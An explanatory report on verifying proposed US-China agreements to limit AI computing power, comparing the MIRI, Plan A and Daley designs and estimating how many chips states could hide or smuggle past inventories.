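# What can still go wrong under a verified agreement to limit AI computing power: secret projects, subverted security and defection

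## What a compute agreement is meant to prevent, and what risk remains

In a compute agreement, states limit or monitor AI development by tracking AI chips and what their owners use them for. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Researchers have drafted several of these agreements, usually with the United States and China as the main parties, but no states have signed one.

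Proposals differ in how much they would forbid. A mild one might require developers to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. A stricter one would halt work on any model whose risks nobody can yet manage. The strictest would keep every state from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at practically every mental task.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, names two dangers that might lead even rivals to negotiate: AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and AI that escapes human control. Both would cross borders, so a state that takes precautions alone weakens its own industry and is still exposed to the danger from its rival's systems. Neither side therefore has much reason to hold back without verification,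 the field's term for checking that the other side is holding back too.

### Why chips are the thing to count

Developers train an AI model by running a very large body of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called the model weights, until its output improves. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task takes the same kind of chip as training it. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it.

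Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. A chip three times as powerful as an H100 counts as three. A compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies. Drafters can limit the number of operations used to train one model, or the number of chips an owner may hold outside monitoring. The number of operations a stock of chips can perform depends on how long it runs. Four thousand chips running for three months do as much arithmetic as twelve thousand running for one, so a small hidden stock can still finish a large job if it goes undetected for long enough.

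The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, sets out the technical case for controlling AI through chips. Training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, takes enormous computing resources. By the brief's figures, the amount had doubled roughly every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. The chips sit in large clusters and data centres, which are easier for outsiders to find than data or an algorithm. Inspectors can also measure chips, and a government can withhold them because they are physical, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Very few firms make the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of them, so a system of control needs the consent of relatively few players.

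Baker and colleagues also choose chips, by ruling out the alternatives. Electricity has too many other uses for anyone to account for all of it, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find. Chips have fewer other uses than electricity and are easier to find than data or algorithms.

The argument is strongest for large projects. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" work, which they define as using thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they add that a far higher cut-off, in the hundreds of thousands of chips, may prove more practical. To police work below such a cut-off, inspectors would have to intrude on modest clusters and even consumer hardware. They would also struggle to distinguish small violations from noise, because they rely on sampling and approximate measurement. But a high cut-off may leave some dangerous work uncovered. Baker and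 colleagues concede that it is not clear whether a frontier model has to run at scale to do serious harm.

Any fixed limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time. Factories make more and better chips, and algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lets developers get the same result with less computing. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. In their view, verification can let governments see the newest capabilities while they prepare defences, and rules on chip manufacture could extend that period at considerable cost.

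### Two questions for the inspectors

Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, anyone who owns or uses a large amount of compute reports it confidentially. Inspectors then check whether the declared uses match their descriptions and follow the rules, and whether there are any undeclared uses. If the declared uses comply and there are no others, all large-scale use complies.

The owner of a declared site, a data centre that it has reported and opened to monitoring, can break the rules by lying about a job, passing off a forbidden training run as something permitted. It can also report the job truthfully and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. Catching the lie means establishing what the chips really did. If the report is truthful, inspectors instead have to test the model or its data against the rules, which takes a different skill and depends on having good tests.

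Undeclared work can happen at declared sites or at unreported ones. At a declared site, chips may run jobs that appear in no report. Inspectors look for these by checking whether the reported jobs add up to what the chips could have done in the period. At an unreported site there are no reports to check, so inspectors first have to discover that the chips exist, whether they are in one building or many.

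A state planning to cheat will choose the gap where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. As a made-up example, suppose inspectors would catch unreported work at a known site 90% of the time but would find a hidden site only 40% of the time. A cheating state would then choose a hidden site, so the chance of catching it would be about 40%, and spending more on inspecting known sites would not raise that chance.

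The rule of thumb fails where a state splits its violation between a known site and a hidden one, with each part too small to attract notice. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin. If an agreement forbids unreported work on 4,000 chips, inspectors could set their detection threshold at 2,000 for each site, so that two violations below the threshold could not add up to 4,000.

### What can fail when verification works

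Residual risk is the likelihood and harm of failures that could still happen when verification works as designed, but much of the equipment that verification would need does not yet exist. Experts whose estimates the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected disagreed about monitoring hardware that rival states could trust. The optimists expected production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimists thought it impossible. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around monitoring devices, whether built into chips or attached to them, until much more research is done. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and espionage need less preparation, though how well they would work is uncertain.

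Even if the equipment arrives and works, inspectors can reach only a degree of confidence, never proof. Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a level that a state might accept. The remaining doubt has several sources.

One remaining risk is that the inventory inspectors start from may be incomplete, because some of a state's chips never entered it or dropped out later. Keeping chips out of the declared stock, or removing them from it, is called diversion. Missing chips do no harm in a warehouse, but a state could install them in a secret data centre and run a secret project there. It could also spread them over a network of sites, each too small to draw attention. Baker and colleagues count scattered chips under one owner's control as a single cluster. This settles their legal status, but inspectors still have the harder task of finding them.

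Security can also be subverted at declared sites. A state may tamper with the devices that monitor its chips, or a thief may copy the weights of a model that its developer trained legally. Theft matters because the stolen model doesn't need to be trained again, and a small number of chips running it could draw less power than a power meter's margin of error.

The last route is open withdrawal, in which a state announces that it is leaving, sends the inspectors home and uses its declared chips for work the agreement prohibited. Everyone knows what is happening, so verification has not failed. Analysts use "defection" for both secret and open breaches.

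Withdrawal shows the difference between detecting a violation and responding to it, which matters for the other routes too. Monitors may miss a violation, or they may detect it and nobody acts. Nuclear arms control assigns these two jobs to different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply and refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council, for a response. An AI inspectorate would probably face the same division. Its evidence may be ambiguous or may implicate a company whose government denies knowing about the violation, and penalties, from sanctions to military attack, also hurt the states that impose them.

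The chance that a violation meets a response is the chance of detecting it multiplied by the chance that the other parties act once it is detected. If detection is 90% likely and action 50% likely (again, invented figures), the chance of a response is 45%, and perfect detection would raise it only to 50%. A flat refusal to admit inspectors is easier to handle, at least on paper, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an agreement can define the refusal itself as a violation.

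A state may also follow every technical rule and still build something dangerous, if the rules are a poor proxy for danger. No inspection can rule this out. For example, confirming that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations does not establish that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues leave writing better rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

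The United States and China have no agreement to limit compute. They have made a series of promises to talk and reached two understandings, one about nuclear weapons and a newer one about military decisions.

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the agreements of autumn 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached by then. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

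Talks revived in May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited China and agreed with Xi to open a dialogue between the governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed that the dialogue would include a further exchange in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit otherwise produced no major breakthroughs.

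The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the American title does not indicate that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the sense researchers use.

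On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such alerts are much weaker than inspection because they depend on the state that has the incident choosing to report it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover even basic procedure, such as who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

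Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent gave more detail the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That extends the Lima understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how far, because Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. Neither government has explained how the arrangement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

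None of this limits how much compute either country may use or gives either the right to count the other's chips. The dialogue comes "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The United States already uses chips as a point of control, but it acts alone and against China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a future inventory of chips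 could rely less on the records of one Taiwanese manufacturer and would need more access to Chinese factories. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and still have to settle tariff cuts and the fate of their trade truce.

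## How the proposed agreements would count and watch AI chips

Researchers outside government have written the detailed plans for counting AI chips, and they disagree about what the count is for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, would use it to halt the development of more capable AI. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, would use it to let the United States and China advance together at an agreed pace. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a looser agreement in which each side may train what it likes as long as it gives warning.

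### MIRI's halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty text for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, so they would postpone it, perhaps for decades, until someone can make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join.

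The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval before starting, and below 10²² anyone may train freely. A lower ceiling of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. States cannot withdraw the many of those models that are already public, but they can still prevent large modifications.

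These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times the maximum number of operations allowed, and by the middle of that year developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they count operations and set the limit low enough to leave a margin for better methods.

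A developer who wants approval must submit the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and estimate the total number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must agree in writing, which gives each government a veto over every medium-sized training run in the other's territory.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. The threshold follows from the draft's limits on training. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed, in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The owner of an unregistered cluster that size could therefore finish a run of 10²² operations, which the rules require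 them to report, in about a week, but a forbidden run of 10²⁴ would take about two years. These times assume that the cluster works alone. The drafters have since added a limit on a cluster's total memory to hinder anyone who links many small ones.

Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners would keep their property, although the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

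A Coalition Technical Body coordinates the inspections and passes everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, which also run their own investigations. Inspectors may stay at a site continuously, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch the chips off. At military and intelligence sites, foreign inspectors visit less often and the agreement relies more on automated checks. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but it reduces physical access at the sites where a government could most easily keep a secret.

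The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country to check suspected undeclared sites, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory before it had any duty to open the site.

Counting chips would not be enough for MIRI's purpose, because algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this number falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now could match one that takes 81 × 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that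 could escape monitoring.

Inspectors would enforce the ban mainly by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. They think a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret effort, but are less sure it would notice a handful of researchers exploring a different approach on ordinary computers.

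### Plan A's shared pace

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends what the group calls Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group considers the plan plausible enough to aim for but isn't predicting that it will happen.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the scenario, the two governments tell the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. They then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and the governments trace the rest through sales records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The governments then move almost all of them into licensed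 data centres, or "whitesites". Each side's auditors may inspect the whitesites in the other's territory.

Existing companies keep training models in the whitesites and selling access to them, but no model may exceed a shared ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling simultaneously and by the same amount. They raise it quickly in the early 2030s, then hold it at about the level of the most gifted humans while AI systems help work out how to make superintelligence safe. The ceiling keeps moving partly because the planners doubt that the deal would survive a very long halt.

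Counting chips is not enough to enforce a limit on AI capability. Auditors also have to know what the chips are doing and how capable the resulting models are, so Plan A relies more on monitoring equipment than a simple ban on large training runs would.

The plan lets the monitored stock of chips grow but restricts algorithmic progress, because new methods spread to secret projects, unlike new chips in monitored data centres. *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, defends this choice. If a state has hidden 1.5% of its chips, and the declared stock then grows tenfold while the hidden stock stays the same, the hidden share falls to about 0.15%.

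The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the extra chips from this growth are "dry tinder", since their owners could quickly turn them to forbidden research if the rules collapsed. Analysts call such a stock a compute overhang. The follow-up acknowledges that a version of the plan could limit chips instead of methods, which would be easier to enforce. A large monitored stock helps against a secret project while the agreement holds but makes the end of the agreement more dangerous, so the choice depends on which failure seems more likely.

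### Daley's warning without a cap

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a bargain that would require much less of the two governments. Training runs could be any size, but anyone planning one above an agreed threshold would have to declare it in advance and let monitors follow it.

National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by Washington and Beijing would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If the two did not match, it could ask for managed access, which is a visit under conditions that let the host protect unrelated secrets. This proposal goes well beyond the incident channel that the two governments have discussed.

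Daley presents the arrangement as a test case and acknowledges that it would not attract anyone in some circumstances. Warning is useful if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither thinks a short lead would last. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would lose by revealing its plans. Monitors must also discover a run before the developer has finished the model and copied it, or the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

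Even if every party complied, an agreement of this kind would miss some advances. Reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare. Better methods can also make it possible to train a dangerous model in a run too small to require reporting. Daley accepts both points and argues only that large training runs are a workable early sign for now.

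Daley worries more about what else the monitors would learn. Records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power or how a laboratory organises its work, and stored records may reveal more as analytical tools improve. Daley therefore wants "filterability", meaning that a monitor can establish compliance without receiving other secrets, and that the host can confirm what the monitor collected. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leakage in six limited tasks. Nobody yet knows whether the approach would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state, and domestic opponents could exploit any remaining doubt.

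### Following one chip

The checks are easier to understand from the point of view of an inspector who follows a single chip through its life.

An AI chip's processor is most likely made by TSMC, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three of the company's plants can make the type most AI chips use. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would watch production from the first stages through testing, packaging and assembly. They could recognise AI chips partly by their unusually large amount of fast memory. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output.

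Arms control offers a precedent for checking what leaves a factory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors monitor former missile plants for thirteen years, weigh vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them. AI chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would also have to follow production inside the factory. They would need the same access to China's growing chip industry.

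The sale of the chip then creates a second set of records, so auditors can compare what the factory shipped with what customers received. If a factory shipped 100,000 chips and its customers recorded 99,200, someone must account for the other 800. Such comparisons work best when the seller and the buyer have different interests, and are less reliable when one government can pressure both.

During shipment and afterwards, the chip could report roughly where it is. Servers at known places would send it a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. This shows which region the chip is in without revealing the building. A state that extracted the key could fake the reply from somewhere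 else, so the check depends on the chip's security.

At the data centre, inspectors check the chip's serial number against the register. Baker and colleagues propose repeating this check at random throughout the chip's life, using identifiers that are hard to copy and cameras to detect removals. They also suggest checking the building's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, so that nobody can add a hidden room for undeclared machines.

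A small random check can reveal missing chips even when the register is very long. Suppose 1% of the registered chips have gone missing and inspectors ask to see 300 picked at random. The chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. That figure barely changes whether the register holds a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But these checks cannot detect chips that their owners never registered, because inspectors pick only from the register.

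Once a chip is running, devices attached to its network cables or power supply can help show whether it is doing the declared work. Under MIRI's draft, a worn-out chip stays on the register until inspectors certify its destruction, which stops owners from reporting working chips as scrap.

People handle AI chips at every stage, and any of them could reveal a violation. Developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. These lists probably left out many others who might notice signs of a violation, such as construction and maintenance workers. Inspectors could regularly meet staff in private and show them some of what their employer has declared, so that an engineer could recognise a false statement. MIRI's draft agreement would also grant asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancel any contract that would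 silence them.

A government can respond by limiting the secret to a small group that it vets carefully and watches closely. Automation makes this easier, because fewer people need to know about a project when AI does more of the work. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, at least in management and in building and maintaining data centres.

### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues arrange the main methods in six layers. One consists of security features built into the AI chips. Two use separate equipment, one to tap the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle verify a whole agreement alone, so using several provides backup if one fails. Three independent layers that each missed 30%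 of violations would together miss less than 3%. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because a government that controls the building and the staff can work against several at once.

Much of the work done by human inspectors could start now, since they already know how to check serial numbers and seal equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says inspectors could verify, today or soon, how much compute there is, where it is, and how it is split between training and running models. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements. They expect rules on what happens inside data centres to take a few years of serious effort.

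*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment is one to two years away, though its author has recommended grants to organisations that are building it and may be inclined to optimism. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they list problems that engineers still have to solve, from designing the network taps to detecting code written to fool the checks. They also say that precise monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions in all.

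Work has started on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes Amodo's own pilot system, which taps network traffic and recomputes some of the work, and a set of H100 racks for trying to defeat it. It also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. A fully verifiable data centre, a verification consortium and shared hardware for testing are still only recommendations in IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026). One to two years therefore looks achievable for a first version at a few sites, but ambitious for every large data centre in two countries.

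Security features inside the chips will probably take longest. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret. Factories would then need to produce the new chips, or technicians would need to modify old ones, which might take another year or two if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

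The two governments would also have to trust the same equipment. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, American and Chinese authors describe the problem in common terms, though neither government has adopted their proposals. They discuss how to turn broad aims into specific, checkable claims, and they divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They find that the methods vary in maturity, and they call for more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

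Current technology favours blunt rules, because the agreements that restrict developers least depend most on equipment that engineers have yet to finish. Inspectors can see that a chip is switched off, and Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to detect the training of a new model than to establish that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. MIRI's halt could therefore begin with crude checks, with chips left idle wherever those checks fall short. Plan A needs working monitors before its whitesites can do much useful work, and Daley's arrangement needs records that prove compliance without exposing secrets.

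The table compares the three designs, assuming that each one works as its authors intend.

| Residual risk | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Daley's warning-only arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that never enter the count | Reduces: states must register every cluster above 16 H100e and track new chips | Reduces: auditors control new supply, but about 1.5% of existing chips may stay hidden | Leaves: the secretariat needs an inventory, but the design has no programme for finding hidden chips |
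| Training spread over small sites | Reduces: a low cluster limit and a ban on research into such methods | Leaves: the risk grows as training needs fewer chips | Leaves: a developer could split a run among firms or countries |
| Tampering and theft at declared sites | Reduces the prize: developers train no new frontier models, though older ones remain | Enlarges the prize: whitesites hold ever more capable models, behind heavy security | Leaves: laboratories keep training frontier models, and monitoring may expose some secrets |
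| Progress that needs less compute | Reduces: a research ban, which small groups might evade | Reduces: limits on new methods, which a secret project might rediscover | Leaves: the reporting threshold goes out of date |
| Open withdrawal | Leaves: the chips survive, though states can cap production and disable concentrated sites more easily | Enlarges: a state that leaves has more chips and better models to start from | Leaves: withdrawal ends the warnings, but the race was already under way |

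## Chips missing from the first count

Under any plan for counting chips, governments have to negotiate an inventory before they can take one. This gives a state that intends to cheat advance warning, so it can set chips aside while nobody has the right to count them, then declare the rest. Later spot checks of the register would not reveal the undeclared chips.

US export controls show how advance notice allows stockpiling. Word of planned controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, leaked almost six months before the rules took effect in December 2024. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled a year's supply in that time. Talks on a compute agreement could easily last longer, which would leave more time to stockpile.

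The first count matters because its errors persist. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if governments track every new chip, no more can reach hidden sites, so inspectors need to search for hidden stock only when the agreement begins. But any chips they miss will stay hidden until they are found or wear out. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that gathering chips into declared facilities at the outset would leave an evader little opportunity to keep any back. That is persuasive for chips whose location is known on the first day, but less so for chips that dropped out of the records during the previous year.

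### Comparing production, sales and installed chips

In the first count, investigators would compare factory and customer records with the chips installed in data centres. Suppose manufacturers' records show that a country has received 10 million H100e, and owners can document that they scrapped or re-exported 300,000. The register should then list 9.7 million. If it lists 9.6 million, 100,000 are missing. But if the delivery figures are accurate only to within 1%, that gap could be an accounting error.

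With a manufacturer's list of serial numbers, inspectors can ask what happened to particular chips instead of arguing about the difference between two totals.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Using public sources, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15%, although it looked only for large and conspicuous ones. Of the 4.5 million chips it did not trace to a specific company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

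They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal its location, and a government could enlist companies whose purchases are on record. But auditors under an agreement could demand records that Epoch's researchers never saw.

Errors can enter the count at every stage. Factories produce dies, the pieces of silicon that become processors. An AI chip may contain one die or several, so auditors need to know what happened to each one. The customer's name may also be false. IFP reports that Huawei bought more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies, in violation of US export controls. An accurate count of TSMC's output would have included those dies but assigned them to the wrong customers.

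Sales records are also weak where chips pass through intermediaries. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from 2023 to November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled, but its model allows that none of them went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque, with possible links to China. Even a correct sales record may not show who controls the buyer.

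Some chips are never sold to an outside buyer, so there is no sale to record. Google designs AI chips largely for its own data centres, and Epoch AI's database of clusters covered less than 4% of them in early 2025, compared with 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100s. The database covered about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Google's internal records could account for its missing chips, but finding those made for China would require Chinese cooperation.

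Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, foreign monitors would accompany domestic officials as they moved chips into declared facilities. Owners would avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, which should make the chips easier to count. The draft bans scrapping chips without oversight, but the ban cannot cover chips scrapped before the agreement. If an owner says it scrapped a batch two years earlier, inspectors may have only the owner's paperwork as evidence.

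### How much China could withhold

In a supplement on covert projects, Plan A's designers estimate how much of the world's AI compute China could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. They assume that China begins a competent effort a year before the deal and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. Their 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for later detection.

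The condition about evidence matters a lot, because American officials might strongly suspect a diversion of this size and still be unable to prove it. If the designers left equal probability on either side of the interval, there is also about a 10% chance that the true figure is above 1.4%.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The table converts the percentages into amounts. Its last column assumes that China owns 18 million H100e, or 9% of the total, the share implied by Epoch's figures for 2025.

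| Share of world stock withheld | H100e | Equivalent share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end) | 200,000 | about 1% |
| 0.75% (median) | 1.5 million | about 8% |
| 1.4% (high end) | 2.8 million | about 16% |

These small percentages amount to a lot of compute because the world's stock grows so quickly. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* puts Colossus, a cluster owned by the American company xAI, at 200,000 H100s, which matches the low end of Plan A's range. The median, 1.5 million H100e, is more than twice the roughly 660,000 that xAI had in total at the end of 2025. The world had about 22 million H100e then, so 1.5 million would have been almost 7% of the total, compared with 0.75% in the scenario's 2029.

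In *Introducing Plan A*, governments fail to locate 1.5% of chips. This is a bad case, close to the top of the estimated range. The median estimate leaves 0.75% of the world's compute unaccounted for. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has only about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25%.

The essay also concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. That doesn't follow, because the estimate is a share of the world's compute, and China owns only a small part of it. If China withheld 1.5 million H100e from a stock of 18 million, the world register could be more than 99% complete even though a twelfth of China's stock was missing from it. The missing fraction would be smaller if some of the hidden chips came from outside China's recorded stock, but the American audit would still be less complete than the essay claims.

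Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. This is a reason to expect a fairly complete count if owners cooperate, but it does not measure how much compute a government could remove from those data centres before the count.

### Smuggling as a test

No state has tried to hide AI chips from a joint inventory, so the nearest evidence comes from chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's compute.

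Epoch's researchers estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, they added up cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that: the missing Megaspeed chips and $2.5 billion of servers that US prosecutors say employees of the manufacturer Supermicro diverted. The researchers then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

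Estimates of the number of smuggled chips depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch assumed that about 25% of diversion is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 H100e of smuggling, an 80% detection rate would imply a total of 250,000, while a 10% rate would imply 2 million.

At the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 they used 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and reached a median of 700,000 chips. To combine the two results, they ran simulations that drew each uncertain number at random many times, and gave the export side more weight.

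Averaging two estimates narrows the range, which is reasonable if their errors are independent. Here they may not be, since both estimates start from smuggling that journalists and prosecutors noticed. If both groups missed a smuggling route, the total would include it only through the researchers' allowances for undetected smuggling, which are educated guesses.

An earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (Grunewald and Fist, 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*). Epoch converts the 140,000 chips to 103,000 H100e. Its own estimate for 2024 is higher, at 159,000 H100e, because it assumes that smugglers carried fewer old chips. Most of Epoch's cumulative total comes from 2025, when it estimates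 that 480,000 H100e entered China and about half the chips were from Nvidia's newer, more powerful generation.

The two estimates support each other less than their similarity suggests, because Epoch borrowed CNAS's approach to the resale market and many of its ranges. Grunewald and Fist did gather some evidence of their own, finding 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but Grunewald and Fist warn that the sellers' figures are patchy and probably unreliable.

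Smuggling gives some reason to doubt the top of Plan A's range. Epoch estimates smuggled chips for 2025 at 480,000 H100e, about 2% of the world's stock, which is more than Plan A's high figure of 1.4% for a year's effort. But Epoch counts all smuggled chips, including those that prosecutors know about, while Plan A's figure covers only what China could take without leaving unambiguous evidence.

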